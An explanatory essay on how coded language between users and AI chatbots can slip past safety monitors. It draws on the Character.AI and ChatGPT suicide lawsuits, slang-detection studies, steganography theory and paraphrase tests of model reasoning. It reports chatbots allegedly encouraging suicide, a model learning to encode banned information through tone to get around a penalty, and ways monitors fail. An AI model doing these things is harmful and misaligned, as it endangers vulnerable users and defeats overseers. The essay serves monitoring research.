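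In a role-played romance, the exchange about "home" is normal, so the family's case depends on what the word had come to mean. Tech Justice Law, one of two groups that represented Sewell's parents, alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot kept steering the conversation back to suicide and to "shifting" dimensions. If so, "home" probably meant the character's fictional world, which he could reach only by dying. The quoted messages don't show that he and the chatbot agreed on this meaning. Perhaps only Sewell used the phrase that way, in which case they hadn't invented a code together and the chatbot's reply fit his meaning by accident.

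The bot allegedly responded no better when Sewell wrote plainly about suicide. According to TechSpot, the complaint describes him voicing doubts and the bot replying that they were no reason not to go ahead. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), his mother told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never said it wasn't human or urged him to talk to someone who could help.

A filter on the bot's output could have caught its reply to his plain statement, which was recognisably about suicide, but would have had almost nothing to detect in its affectionate reply to "come home". If the complaint is right, though, the service had already failed to act when he wrote in plain English, so decoding the phrase would have been little use.

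The rest of the record might make the phrase's meaning clearer. Garcia testified that her lawyers had read other statements Sewell made in his last minutes, but that she could not see them because the company called them trade secrets. A provider can therefore withhold the context that explains a phrase, even from a user's parents.

A Character.AI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company moderated its characters partly with blocklists of forbidden terms and was adding more tools. In court, the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' messages as speech. The judge had rejected that argument by the time Garcia testified in September 2025.

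The allegations never went to trial. Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026.

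### Austin Gordon and a children's book

*Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) reports that Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, started using ChatGPT in early 2023, partly to come up with inside jokes to share with his girlfriend. By late 2024 he called the chatbot "Juniper" and it called him "Seeker". When GPT-4o came back in August 2025 after users protested its removal, Gordon was relieved and greeted it as "the old model Juniper".

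Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026) draws on the complaint and all 289 pages of the man's last conversation, and lets readers follow how a phrase acquired its meaning.

On 8 October 2025, Gordon opened a chat later titled "Goodnight Moon", after the Margaret Wise Brown picture book he had loved as a child. He asked what the end of consciousness might be like, and ChatGPT described it as a painless stopping point. It encouraged him to read the book as a rehearsal for mortality, according to Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide*. The next day it helped him rewrite the text as a personal farewell to the world. Over the following weeks, the two often called death a "quieting" or "quiet in the house". ChatGPT wrote that this was how "real endings" should feel, and that it was sane to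 prefer one.

Gordon's last message consisted of "Quiet in the house" and the title of the book. Futurism dates it to 28 October, while CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* implies that the conversation ended about two days later. Police found his body on 2 November.

Gordon and ChatGPT invented this code together. Gordon brought the book, ChatGPT supplied much of the interpretation, and both kept using the code. Someone who read only the last message would probably think it was about bedtime, but the meaning would be hard to miss for anyone who had read the previous few weeks of chats.

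ChatGPT had spelled out the phrase's private meaning itself and approved of it, so it didn't mistake the phrase for something harmless, at least in the weeks before the last message. If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT understood Gordon well enough and still responded badly, whereas Character.AI's bot may have taken "home" literally.

ChatGPT had been more cautious when the conversation was in plain language. In late August, Gordon asked it about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT and whose parents were suing OpenAI. The model first dismissed the story as a rumour. When Gordon gave it evidence, it warned that language that imitates intimacy can deepen the isolation of someone at risk. Gordon said Raine's chats sounded like his own, and ChatGPT replied that it was aware of the danger.

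About six weeks later, the model was writing something similar to what it had warned about. The private vocabulary may have helped hide the resemblance, but one before-and-after comparison can't establish that. The second conversation was also far longer, and in the first the model was discussing someone else's death.

Gordon's mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in January 2026. OpenAI told CBS News that the death was "a very tragic situation", that it was reviewing the filings, and that it had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. In February, the Superior Court of California grouped the suit with 11 others over ChatGPT and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned (*Order Re*, 2026).

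Among other remedies, Gray wants the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when suicide comes up. That would require software that can detect the subject. In this conversation, the software would have had many chances to detect it before the last message, because some of ChatGPT's own replies were close to explicit.

### Why the last message looks harmless

A blocklist would miss "I could come home right now", which contains no word a company could sensibly forbid. A classifier that scores single messages is better than a blocklist at catching paraphrases, but it could also miss this message because the message has an obvious innocent meaning.

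The effect of the missing history can be written as a calculation of odds. Let $R$ mean that the user is at immediate risk, $\bar R$ that the user isn't, $m$ the latest message and $h$ the conversation before it. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid m, h)}{P(\bar R \mid m, h)} = \frac{P(R \mid h)}{P(\bar R \mid h)} \times \frac{P(m \mid R, h)}{P(m \mid \bar R, h)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of danger before the message arrives. The second is how much more likely a user at risk would be to write that message than a user who isn't. A check on single messages omits $h$ from both fractions.

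Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 users who role-play a romance is at immediate risk, and that these users are twice as likely as the others to write that they could come home right now. The message then raises the odds that a user is at immediate risk from 1:999 to 2:999, a probability of about 0.2%. If a monitor flagged every message like it, about 499 out of 500 flags would be mistakes, so it makes sense for a monitor to let the message pass.

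The monitor might also have read the earlier conversation, in which the user talked plainly about suicide and described home as somewhere outside this life. If such a history is 200 times as common among users at immediate risk, the odds of immediate risk are 200:999 before the message arrives, a probability of about 17%. The history also makes the message stronger evidence, because now that "home" has this meaning, a user at risk might be 50 times as likely as other users to write the sentence, rather than twice as likely. The odds then become 10,000:999, a probability of about 91%.

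At 17%, someone should already be checking on the user. A monitor with the whole conversation might therefore not need to decode the phrase, because the earlier plain statements would be enough.

Real conversations are harder than this. Plenty of harmless role play involves death and other worlds, so the true figure could be well below 200. Readers of these complaints also know how the conversations ended, and that hindsight probably makes "quiet in the house" look clearer than it would have been to a reviewer in October 2025. In the experiment with "the goose hangs high", people who had learned the phrase's meaning overestimated how easily others would guess it.

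### Safeguards that weaken as a chat gets longer

A long conversation gives a monitor more evidence, but it can also make the model less safe. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published about six weeks before Gordon opened his last chat, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline (988 in the US) when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

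ChatGPT mentioned the hotline only once in Gordon's 289 pages, according to Futurism. That fits the pattern OpenAI described, though it doesn't prove that length was the cause.

This weakening differs from the problem of a monitor that sees too little, which can be given more text. The model already has much of the text and behaves worse because of it. OpenAI didn't explain why. One likely reason is that after hundreds of tender messages about endings, the model tends to continue with another. Safety training may also include few conversations that long. If the chat outgrew the context window, the model may have lost some of the early warning signs while the mood they had created carried on.

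A week after that post, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and introduce parental controls within a month. The Decoder later reported that, with an updated GPT-5, the share of suicide-related responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%, and that OpenAI put the model's reliability in long, difficult conversations at over 95%. These gains might not have helped Gordon, who had gone back to GPT-4o.

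In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries that carry warning signs from one chat to another. It also trained its models further on signs that build up slowly within a single chat. In tests on long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI again gave no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 30% to 45%, which would leave more than half of the responses unsafe. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

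The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score may matter more when a chat contains a private phrase. A note that the user "often discusses *Goodnight Moon*" would be true, but it wouldn't reveal the danger to a model that hadn't read the original chat.

All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and none separates private phrases from other indirect signs of distress. Researchers could separate them with a fairly simple experiment. They could write long conversations in which a phrase gradually comes to mean suicide, then end half with the phrase and half with the same thing in plain words. If a model responded safely to the plain words but not to the phrase, the code would be the problem. If it failed on both, the length or mood of the conversation would be the more likely cause.

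### Whether anyone was evading oversight

There is little sign in either case that anyone was trying to avoid notice, as the term "evading oversight" suggests. Gordon left notes asking his friends and family to read the conversation titled "Goodnight Moon". He may have kept it from them while he was alive, or from the therapist and psychiatrist he was seeing, but he would hardly have told people where to find the code if he had wanted it to stay secret.

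Sewell could have chosen "come home" because it was easier to write than the plain words, or because it belonged to the story he and the character were telling. People often use gentle expressions for death without meaning to deceive anyone. The complaints also don't establish that either chatbot had an aim of its own, since both could have produced these replies by continuing an affectionate conversation in the same style.

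It is better to say that the safeguards missed the phrases. Whether anyone meant to hide makes no difference to the outcome for the person in danger, but it affects what a provider should look for. A detector built to find concealment would search for strange symbols, encodings or sudden changes of vocabulary. It would not have flagged "come home" or "quiet in the house", which were plain English and had been part of the conversation for some time.

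Intent also affects what the provider should do next. Closing the account is reasonable when a user hides a crime behind code words, but it could cut off a user in distress from something they depend on without giving them anyone else to turn to. In August 2025, OpenAI described human review only for users who planned to harm others, so even if software had decoded Gordon's phrase, a person might not have seen it.

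OpenAI could also have checked what its own model was writing. Gordon's last message was cryptic, but in the weeks before it, ChatGPT had praised death in fairly plain language. OpenAI's classifiers were supposed to block such replies.

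## Software that finds and decodes coded slang

Companies that run forums and social networks had to deal with coded language long before people chatted with AI models. Their simplest tool is a list of banned words, which people get around by substituting ordinary words, such as "pot" for marijuana. Banning "pot" would also remove posts about cooking, so researchers have written programs that analyze how people use a word, not just the word itself.

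*Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) separates the two jobs of such a program: detection, which means noticing that someone is using a word in a hidden sense, and identification, which means working out that sense. A person can often detect a code without identifying it. Someone who reads that a dealer's "ice" is less pure than advertised will realise that it isn't frozen water, but may not know that it is methamphetamine. With "the dentist", detection is harder. Once a reviewer suspects a code, a few more messages might be enough to show that it means a meeting.

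### Noticing that a word is out of place

When a word changes its meaning, the words around it usually change too. "Popcorn" normally appears near "eat" or "chocolate", but on a drug market it appears near slang for marijuana. *Reading Thieves' Cant* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduces Cantreader, a program that uses this pattern. It represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, so words with similar surroundings get similar vectors.

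Vectors from separate training runs don't match, because training starts from random numbers. When the researchers trained a standard program twice on the same text, a word's two vectors had an average similarity of only 0.49, where 1 would mean a perfect match. So they trained a single network on two collections of text at once and gave each word one vector per collection. When both collections were the same text, the average similarity was 0.98. With this method, a low score was a sign that people used the word differently in the two collections.

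Cantreader looks for words that people use differently on a criminal forum and on Reddit, but similarly on Reddit and in Wikipedia. For example, the similarity in usage of "popcorn" was 0.256 between Reddit and Silk Road, an illegal drug market, and 0.474 between Reddit and Wikipedia. The comparison with Wikipedia removes words that are used unusually only on Reddit, such as "damage", which Reddit users mostly wrote when discussing computer games, while Silk Road users meant ordinary damage.

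The researchers ran Cantreader on four criminal forums, and it flagged 3,462 words as jargon. These included 598 (77%) of the 774 jargon words the researchers already knew. They checked 200 of the other flagged words by hand and judged 91% of them to be real jargon.

Zhu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from known drug names and looking for words that could replace them. Their program collects sentences that contain a name such as "heroin" and hides the name. BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, then guesses what was there. Some sentences are no use for this, since "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about jobs or gold. The program keeps a sentence only if a drug name is among BERT's top five guesses. It then gives every word $c$ in BERT's vocabulary a score by adding up its probabilities over the remaining sentences $m$:

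$$w_c = \sum_{m} P(c \mid m)$$

An innocent-looking word that fits many of the gaps, such as "pot", gets a high score.

In about 1.3 million Reddit posts from drug-related forums, five of the program's ten highest-scoring words were known drug slang. In posts from other sites, it got four out of ten right for weapons and seven out of ten for sex. Accuracy was lower across the top 100 words, at 36% for drugs and about 20% for each of the other two subjects. The true figures are probably a little higher, because some of the apparent mistakes were real slang missing from the reference lists.

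Zhu and colleagues also tried Cantreader on their drug posts, and none of its top 20 candidates was right. They found it very sensitive to its settings and could not reproduce its published accuracy, even after contacting its creators several times. The 91% may come from one well-tuned setup, and moderators probably shouldn't expect the same accuracy on a new forum.

### Working out the meaning

Cantreader looks for a word's category rather than an exact translation. It starts with broad categories such as "drug" or "software" and moves to narrower ones where it can. It gave a 93% probability that "popcorn" meant marijuana. Even a category as broad as "drug" gives an analyst somewhere to start.

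The program by Zhu and colleagues tries to name the exact drug a slang word refers to. It first discards sentences in which the word seems to have its ordinary sense, such as sentences about cooking when the word is "pot". It then assigns each remaining sentence to one of 33 drugs and picks the drug assigned most often. This choice was correct for 20% of the slang words, compared with 3% from guessing. The program was right 33% of the time when choosing among nine weapons, and 32% when choosing among 12 sexual terms.

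The program counts votes because a single sentence contains so few clues. When the researchers hid a real drug name, the classifier recovered it from one sentence only 24% of the time. Zhu and colleagues note that human experts often can't do this either.

Both programs therefore need a lot of text, preferably by many writers. Cantreader ignores any word that doesn't appear in at least 20 different contexts in both the criminal and the ordinary text. The contexts have to be different because forum users quote and repost each other, and 50 copies of one sentence provide no more information than one. A user who mentions "the dentist" to a model once a week would need almost five months to reach 20 mentions, and many of those might be near-copies such as "dentist moved to Thursday" and "dentist moved to Friday". Adding other users' chats would make the code harder to detect, since nearly all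 of those users would mean an actual dentist.

Zhu and colleagues' method also needs a starting list of forbidden subjects. A provider could write one for drugs or weapons, but it could hardly list every subject that a user and a model might want a private word for.

### Language models and a single post

Newer language models can often recognise slang in a single post because they were trained on an enormous amount of human writing. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One test used 5,895 tweets containing "smack", which can mean heroin. Only 28 were about opioids. GPT-5 found 25 of the 28 and flagged five other tweets, all of which the human labeller had marked as unsure. Gemini found 27 but flagged 45 others.

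The models sometimes caught slang that the human labeller had missed. The labeller had marked a tweet mentioning "actavis" as unrelated to opioids, but all four models flagged it. The researchers then found that a company of that name used to make a codeine cough syrup.

To imitate slang too new for any model to have learned, the researchers took 160 tweets, half of them about opioids, and replaced the slang words with the names of Pokémon characters. On average, the models found 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. The researchers sent tweets to the models in batches, so a model may have seen the same substitute name several times, which would have made the task easier.

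This is impressive, but the models could succeed only when the rest of the tweet hinted at drugs. If "dentist" is code for a status meeting, the message "Dentist moved to Thursday" contains no hint of that meaning.

More examples help a model work out what a term means. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) found this in *IYKYK*, using vocabulary from the white supremacist site Stormfront and a forum for incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Some of the terms are dog whistles, which sound innocent to most people but carry a message for a particular group. Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, correctly defined 45% of the incel terms when given little more than the word itself, and 90% when given fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word.

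For Stormfront, the figure with ten posts was only 73.5%, hardly better than with one. Its members use more acronyms and symbols, and context doesn't reveal what the letters of an acronym stand for. The example posts can also mislead the model. Some forum members use "apache" in a joke about transgender people, but all ten posts the model received were about real helicopters.

Many codes are easier to notice because they look strange. Some Chinese-speaking reviewers on Google Maps hide complaints by writing words that sound like the ones they mean. *Bu hao chi* ("not tasty"), said quickly, sounds like *bao chi*, which can be written with the characters for "newspaper" and "eat". Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on such reviews. The models found 79% to 92% of the coded reviews, and 67% to 77% of their flags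 were correct.

A phrase like "newspaper eat" looks odd even to a reader who doesn't know what it means, but an ordinary word with a new meaning does not. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference using 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. With no special guidance, GPT-5.4 recognised 80% of the posts that contained altered spellings as coded, but only 56% of those that gave an existing word or sign a new meaning. One example of the second kind is "Keep Yourself Safe", whose initials, KYS, are also an abbreviation of "kill yourself".

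The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a list of 11 ways people hide meaning. Its results rose to 94% for altered spellings and 71% for existing words with new meanings. It still missed almost three in ten of the new meanings, even though most were widely shared and a model could have learned them in training, unlike one user's own name for a meeting.

"Dentist moved to Thursday" looks like an ordinary message, so a monitor has to find the clue elsewhere, perhaps in the conversation where the joke began or in a later message where "dentist" doesn't fit its ordinary meaning, such as one about the dentist presenting the quarterly sales figures. The models of late 2026 would probably do better than those in these tests, but they can't use a clue that isn't in the text they receive.

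### How many uses give a code away

Mathematicians have a way to estimate how much coded text someone needs in order to break a code. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), called it the unicity distance. It is the length at which only one solution still makes sense, and for ordinary ciphers it is approximately

$$U = \frac{H(K)}{D}$$

Here $H(K)$ is the size of the key in bits, or the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out the right key. $D$ is the redundancy of the language, which is how many bits of evidence each letter provides because language is partly predictable. In English, for example, a "u" almost always follows a "q".

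A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, in the same way throughout a message. There are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) ways to rearrange the alphabet, so the key is about 88.4 bits. If all letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry 4.7 bits of information. In real English a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, which leaves 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter. The unicity distance is therefore 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters.

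Before that point, some wrong keys also turn the message into readable English. After $n$ letters, the expected number of these is roughly

$$2^{\,88.4 - 3.2n}$$

With 15 letters, more than a trillion wrong solutions still read as English. With 28, the expected number is less than one, so a solution that reads as English is probably correct.

A similar calculation works for a code word. Suppose "the dentist" could have any of 4,096 equally likely meanings. Since 4,096 is 2¹², a reader needs 12 bits of evidence to find the right one. If each message that uses the word rules out seven of every eight remaining meanings, it provides 3 bits. The number of possible meanings then falls from 4,096 to 512, 64, 8 and 1, so four uses are enough.

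The code-word example is idealised. Shannon stated his estimate for ciphers and explicitly excluded codes. In practice nobody has a complete list of possible meanings, and some are far more likely than others. Different messages may also provide the same evidence. "Dentist moved to Thursday" suggests that "dentist" means something on a calendar, and "dentist moved to Friday" adds almost nothing. A complaint that the dentist ran late because two managers argued about the budget might be enough on its own to identify the meaning.

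The calculation also assumes the reader already knows the word is a code. If every message fits the ordinary meaning as well as the private one, more messages don't help the reader choose between them. Shannon described similar ciphers, in which several solutions remain plausible however much text the code-breaker collects. A user could produce the same effect by accident if they only ever asked for help with rescheduling the dentist.

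Still, a reader who is looking for a hidden meaning often seems able to work it out from a few uses. Llama got most of the incel terms right from ten posts, without choosing from a list.

### A monitor that saw the code begin

In Shannon's analysis, the two sides exchange the key by a route the enemy can't intercept, such as a messenger, so the enemy has to work everything out from the coded messages. A user and a model normally have no such route. The model can learn what "the dentist" means only from the text it receives, which passes through the provider. A monitor with the full conversation therefore gets the key along with the messages and doesn't have to decipher anything.

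Good evidence supports this argument. Even the weakest model that Carmeli and colleagues tested could read most of GPT-4o's coded messages once it had the word list, and the final message in Austin Gordon's last chat could be understood from the earlier weeks of that chat. People who overhear a conversation also understand it better when they have heard all of it, though not as well as the people who took part.

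The argument fails if the parties agreed on the meaning elsewhere, as when two friends choose a code word over dinner. If one of them then asks a model to write the other a note that uses the word, the model can do so without being told what it means. The code is between the two friends, and the provider is no more able to read it than an email company would be.

To act on a word's private meaning, a model needs information that reveals it. That information may be outside the visible conversation, for instance in an uploaded file or a saved memory, so a monitor should see everything that was in the model's context window. Even then, the monitor may not find a single message that defines the word, because a meaning can build up over weeks, as it did in Gordon's chat.

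A provider also can't review a conversation that it has deleted or that is encrypted with a key only the customer holds. If a user and a model agreed on a code word in January, the user may still remember it in June, after the transcript is gone. A monitor running during the January conversation could have caught the explanation of the word, because the model had to read it too. When someone runs a model on their own computer, there is usually no outside monitor for either conversation.

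Where the full record does exist, reading it again and again is expensive. Suppose that messages average 200 tokens and that a monitor rereads the entire conversation whenever a new one arrives. Over $n$ messages, it reads

$$200 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For a conversation of 1,000 messages, this comes to about 100 million, or 500 times as many as if the monitor had read each message once.

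A provider can reduce the cost by storing some of the monitor's calculations or by checking less often. It can also use a filter that takes little compute to choose which conversations to read in full, but this only works if the filter detects something unusual. Carpenter and colleagues had a month's sample of about 100 million tweets, so they used a list of slang words to select tweets before running the language models. Such a list can't catch a word that nobody has added. For "lean", which can mean a drink made with codeine, the selection still left about 57,000 tweets, and they ran only one of the four models on them.

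The monitor might need fewer resources if it kept a short glossary of the new meanings that the user and the model gave to words, and consulted it when reading later messages. This should work well for "the dentist", whose meaning came from a single joke, but less reliably for "quiet in the house", which gained its meaning gradually. A mistake in the glossary would affect how the monitor read everything afterwards.

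### Games, novels and nicknames

A monitor that was good at noticing private codes would find many, most of them harmless. A novelist might ask a model to help with a story about smugglers who call their drug "moonwater". Someone playing a fantasy game with a model might plan a murder in a made-up dialect. Like criminal conversations, these involve crimes and words an outsider wouldn't understand. Family nicknames are even more common, and couples tend to have several private expressions, so a perfect detector would flag almost every couple.

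Even people who know the language can mistake ordinary speech for code. Wan and colleagues found an expression in a Chinese review that looked like one of the sound-based codes they were collecting, but it was Beijing dialect for "pulling strings".

False alarms are a bigger problem when real codes are rare. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese-language restaurant reviews and found that only 19, or 0.35%, were coded. Coded reviews made up a much larger share of the collection they used to test the models, 900 out of 7,744, because they had searched for more examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79% of these coded reviews, and 77% of its flags were correct. It must therefore have wrongly flagged about 3% of the uncoded reviews.

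If the model did equally well on 10,000 ordinary restaurant reviews, it would find about 28 of the 35 coded ones and wrongly flag about 310 others, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be mistakes. It would probably do better in practice, because around a fifth of the uncoded reviews in the test collection were included only because they looked suspicious. But chats with a model have far more room for jokes and invented worlds than restaurant reviews do.

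Finding a real code doesn't prove wrongdoing either. Firoozfar and colleagues point out that vulnerable people use coded language to protect themselves, and that how someone hides a meaning doesn't reveal why they hid it. They warn against using their method to remove posts automatically, and suggest that other models or human reviewers should judge the writer's intent and the possible harm.

Decoding can therefore prevent some false alarms. A monitor that decodes "the dentist" as a Monday meeting can skip human review, while one that only detects an odd use of the word may have to send the chat to a reviewer, which intrudes on the user's privacy.

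## Private codes compared with steganography

A monitor can decode a nickname only if it detects that there is something to decode. Steganography is meant to prevent that detection by hiding one message inside another that looks innocent.

The usual illustration of steganography is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described in 1984. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will carry letters between them, but he reads every letter and will stop if one looks suspicious. A cipher would fail even if the warden could never break it, because he would see that it was a cipher. The prisoners need to write letters that look to him like ordinary news.

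A user and a model with a private code are in a position similar to the prisoners', with the monitor as the warden, but they have two disadvantages. Prisoners can agree on a method before their arrest, whereas a user and a model normally have to agree on what a word means in messages that pass through the monitor. The provider can also show a message to another copy of the model, with or without the earlier conversation, and see how the copy responds.

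Simmons's prisoners both want to escape, so both have something to hide. With a private code, often only the user would, and in the case of "the dentist" nobody does. But a model with an aim of its own could be both sender and receiver. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and use that text to write what follows, so such a model might leave itself notes that a monitor couldn't understand.

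### Ciphers, hidden messages and agreed meanings

Rot13 is a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. If someone uses it to tell a friend "Meeting moved to Thursday", the message becomes "Zrrgvat zbirq gb Guhefqnl", which nobody would mistake for ordinary conversation. But once the friends have agreed on the rule, they can use it to send any message, including ones neither had thought of when they agreed.

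To hide the message instead, the sender could agree with the recipient that a numbered list means Thursday and a bulleted one means Wednesday, then write a shopping list. The words on the list have their ordinary meaning, and the information is in the choice of layout, which most readers ignore.

In a code of agreed meanings, the sender might write "dentist moved to Thursday", where one of the words has a different meaning that the sender and recipient have agreed on. The message is still in the visible words.

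A code that a user and a model invent together relies on agreed meanings. When it uses ordinary words, it can go unnoticed, like a secret message hidden in a shopping list. The alchemical signs that some ChatGPT users and their personas used in 2025 are as conspicuous as a cipher.

A code is also less flexible than a cipher. A user can't use "the dentist" to discuss a bank account. The user and the model need another code word for that, and usually another explanation, which gives the monitor another chance to see the code explained.

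### Measuring what a message is worth to each reader

Computer scientists have traditionally called a message steganographic if an observer can't statistically distinguish it from innocent messages. To apply this definition, the observer has to know what innocent messages look like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular for a model's reasoning, because collecting innocent examples requires already being able to identify them. A normal conversation between a user and a model who have been joking together for a year would be at least as hard to define.

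They instead look at what people or models can do after reading the message. If a letter about the weather helps the second prisoner find an unlocked gate but doesn't help an equally clever stranger, the letter probably contained something that only the prisoner could read. By this definition, a message is steganographic to the extent that it helps a reader who can decode it more than one who can't.

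Let $Z$ be the message and $U$ a reader's score on some task, such as the share of questions answered correctly. The value of the message to the insider is the improvement in that score:

$$I_{\text{insider}} = U_{\text{insider}}(\text{with } Z) - U_{\text{insider}}(\text{without } Z)$$

The value to the outsider, $I_{\text{outsider}}$, is calculated in the same way. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two:

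$$\Delta_{\text{steg}} = I_{\text{insider}} - I_{\text{outsider}}$$

Dividing by the insider's improvement gives the share of the message's value that the outsider misses:

$$\widetilde{\Delta}_{\text{steg}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{steg}}}{I_{\text{insider}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{outsider}}}{I_{\text{insider}}}$$

In the picture experiment by Carmeli and colleagues, GPT-4o described flags in an invented vocabulary. A GPT-4o receiver with the word list chose the right flag out of ten with an accuracy of 0.98, and a GPT-4o overseer did so with an accuracy of 0.53. Without any message, each would have had an accuracy of 0.10, so the message raised the receiver's accuracy by 0.88 and the overseer's by 0.43. The gap between these gains is 0.45, which means the overseer missed about 51% of the message's value to the receiver.

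Strictly, the formula measures the best use that each reader could make of the message. The overseer probably fell short of that, because it didn't know the sender was using an invented vocabulary. GPT-4o receivers that knew about the vocabulary, but didn't have the list, scored 0.71. If they are treated as the outsiders, the gap for the same flags falls to 0.27, or about 31% of the value. Much of the apparent secrecy was due to the overseer not suspecting a code.

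For "dentist moved to Thursday", suppose the task is to say which appointment moved. Insiders always answer correctly, and nobody could do so without the message, so the gap equals the code's opacity. That is 0.75 for the strangers who saw only that message and 0.05 for those who read the whole conversation.

### What makes the gap larger or smaller

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models whose codes they had set up themselves. In the simplest test, they encoded a growing share of the words in a model's reasoning in Rot13 before showing it to an outsider. The share of the reasoning's value that an equally capable outsider missed rose smoothly from zero, when all the words were plain, to one, when all were in cipher. A smaller model gained more from the plain text than the model that wrote it did, because the smaller model was worse at the problems to begin with. This made the gap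 negative, so the comparison is informative only if the two readers have similar abilities.

In another test, models kept track in writing of whether a coin showed heads or tails. One model had learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a second could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. A model that knew none of these code words missed 92% of the value of the second model's text, while one that knew only "Sun" and "Moon" missed 29%. When a model that knew no code words read text that used only "Sun" and "Moon", it missed 70%. The last two readers each lacked two words, so the number of unknown words is a poor guide to how much a reader will miss. Perhaps knowing "Sun" and "Moon" helped the better-informed reader work out "East" and "West".

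Outsiders also did better when the researchers made them think for longer. The gap for the coin texts shrank, and the outsiders more often worked out explicitly that "Sun" meant heads. This is encouraging for monitoring because providers can give monitors more time to think, although this code was tiny and only had to distinguish heads from tails.

The gap also depends on the question. Rot13 doesn't change numerals, so outsiders could still find the answer to a maths problem from a partly enciphered solution. They did much worse at telling whether the text mentioned being in a test, because only the words showed that. Similarly, "Dentist moved to Thursday" hides what has moved but not the day.

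### A gap is not a motive

The definition drops the requirement that a message look innocent, so a page of Rot13 can have the largest possible gap even though anyone can see that it is in cipher. Like opacity, the definition also does not depend on intent.

Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them using only its summary. In the training data, English applicants always failed and Welsh ones always succeeded. When the researchers penalised the model for mentioning nationality, it learned to signal nationality through tone, writing negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. Its decisions matched the biased data about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the intended rule, which was whether income exceeded expenses.

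A filter for the words "English" and "Welsh" would have missed this information, but anyone who read for tone could have found it. The model from before that training could predict the decisions from the summaries just as well, so there was no positive gap.

A provider could use the measure most easily when the model is reading the code. The provider could give "dentist moved to Thursday, help me get out of it" to two copies of the model, one with the earlier conversation and one without, and compare the emails they write. It can't do this when the model writes in code to the user, because it has no copy of the user to test. Anwar and colleagues also note that the effects have to appear while someone is measuring them. If two parties agree on a phrase in January and first act on it in June, a test in February would find no gap.

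### Rewording a model's reasoning

A warden who suspected hidden messages could rewrite every letter in his own words before delivering it. The news about the family would still get through, but a signal in the choice of words or the layout probably wouldn't. Anthropic has used the same idea to look for hidden content in its models' reasoning.

In 2025, researchers took 10,000 pieces of reasoning that had led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers in maths, and had another model reword them. They then trained one copy of the underlying base model on the original texts and another on the reworded ones. The two copies solved almost the same share of maths problems, whereas the copy trained on the originals should have done better if their wording or layout had contained useful signals. Copies trained to leave the reasoning blank, or to count to 3,000 before answering, did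 poorly, so the reasoning was useful for what it said and not just for the extra time it gave the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, repeats the test on a much stronger model, using 9,000 maths texts. Its example of what the test might catch is a model that records one bit of information by choosing a bulleted or a numbered list, then uses that bit later. The model's accuracy was again very similar with the original and the reworded reasoning. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses from its reasoning on maths tasks.

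This is good evidence about maths, but it doesn't cover everything the model does. The texts involved no tools such as web search, and they came from a version of the model that hadn't finished training. Rewording also can't reveal something important that a model has left out of its written reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues also object that some hidden signals survive rewording, and that the test could miss a code the original model had used if the base model fails to learn it. They add that clumsy rewording could remove ordinary steps of the argument, making it look as if there had been a code. These criticisms are fair, though no other leading developer had reported running the test when Anwar and colleagues wrote.

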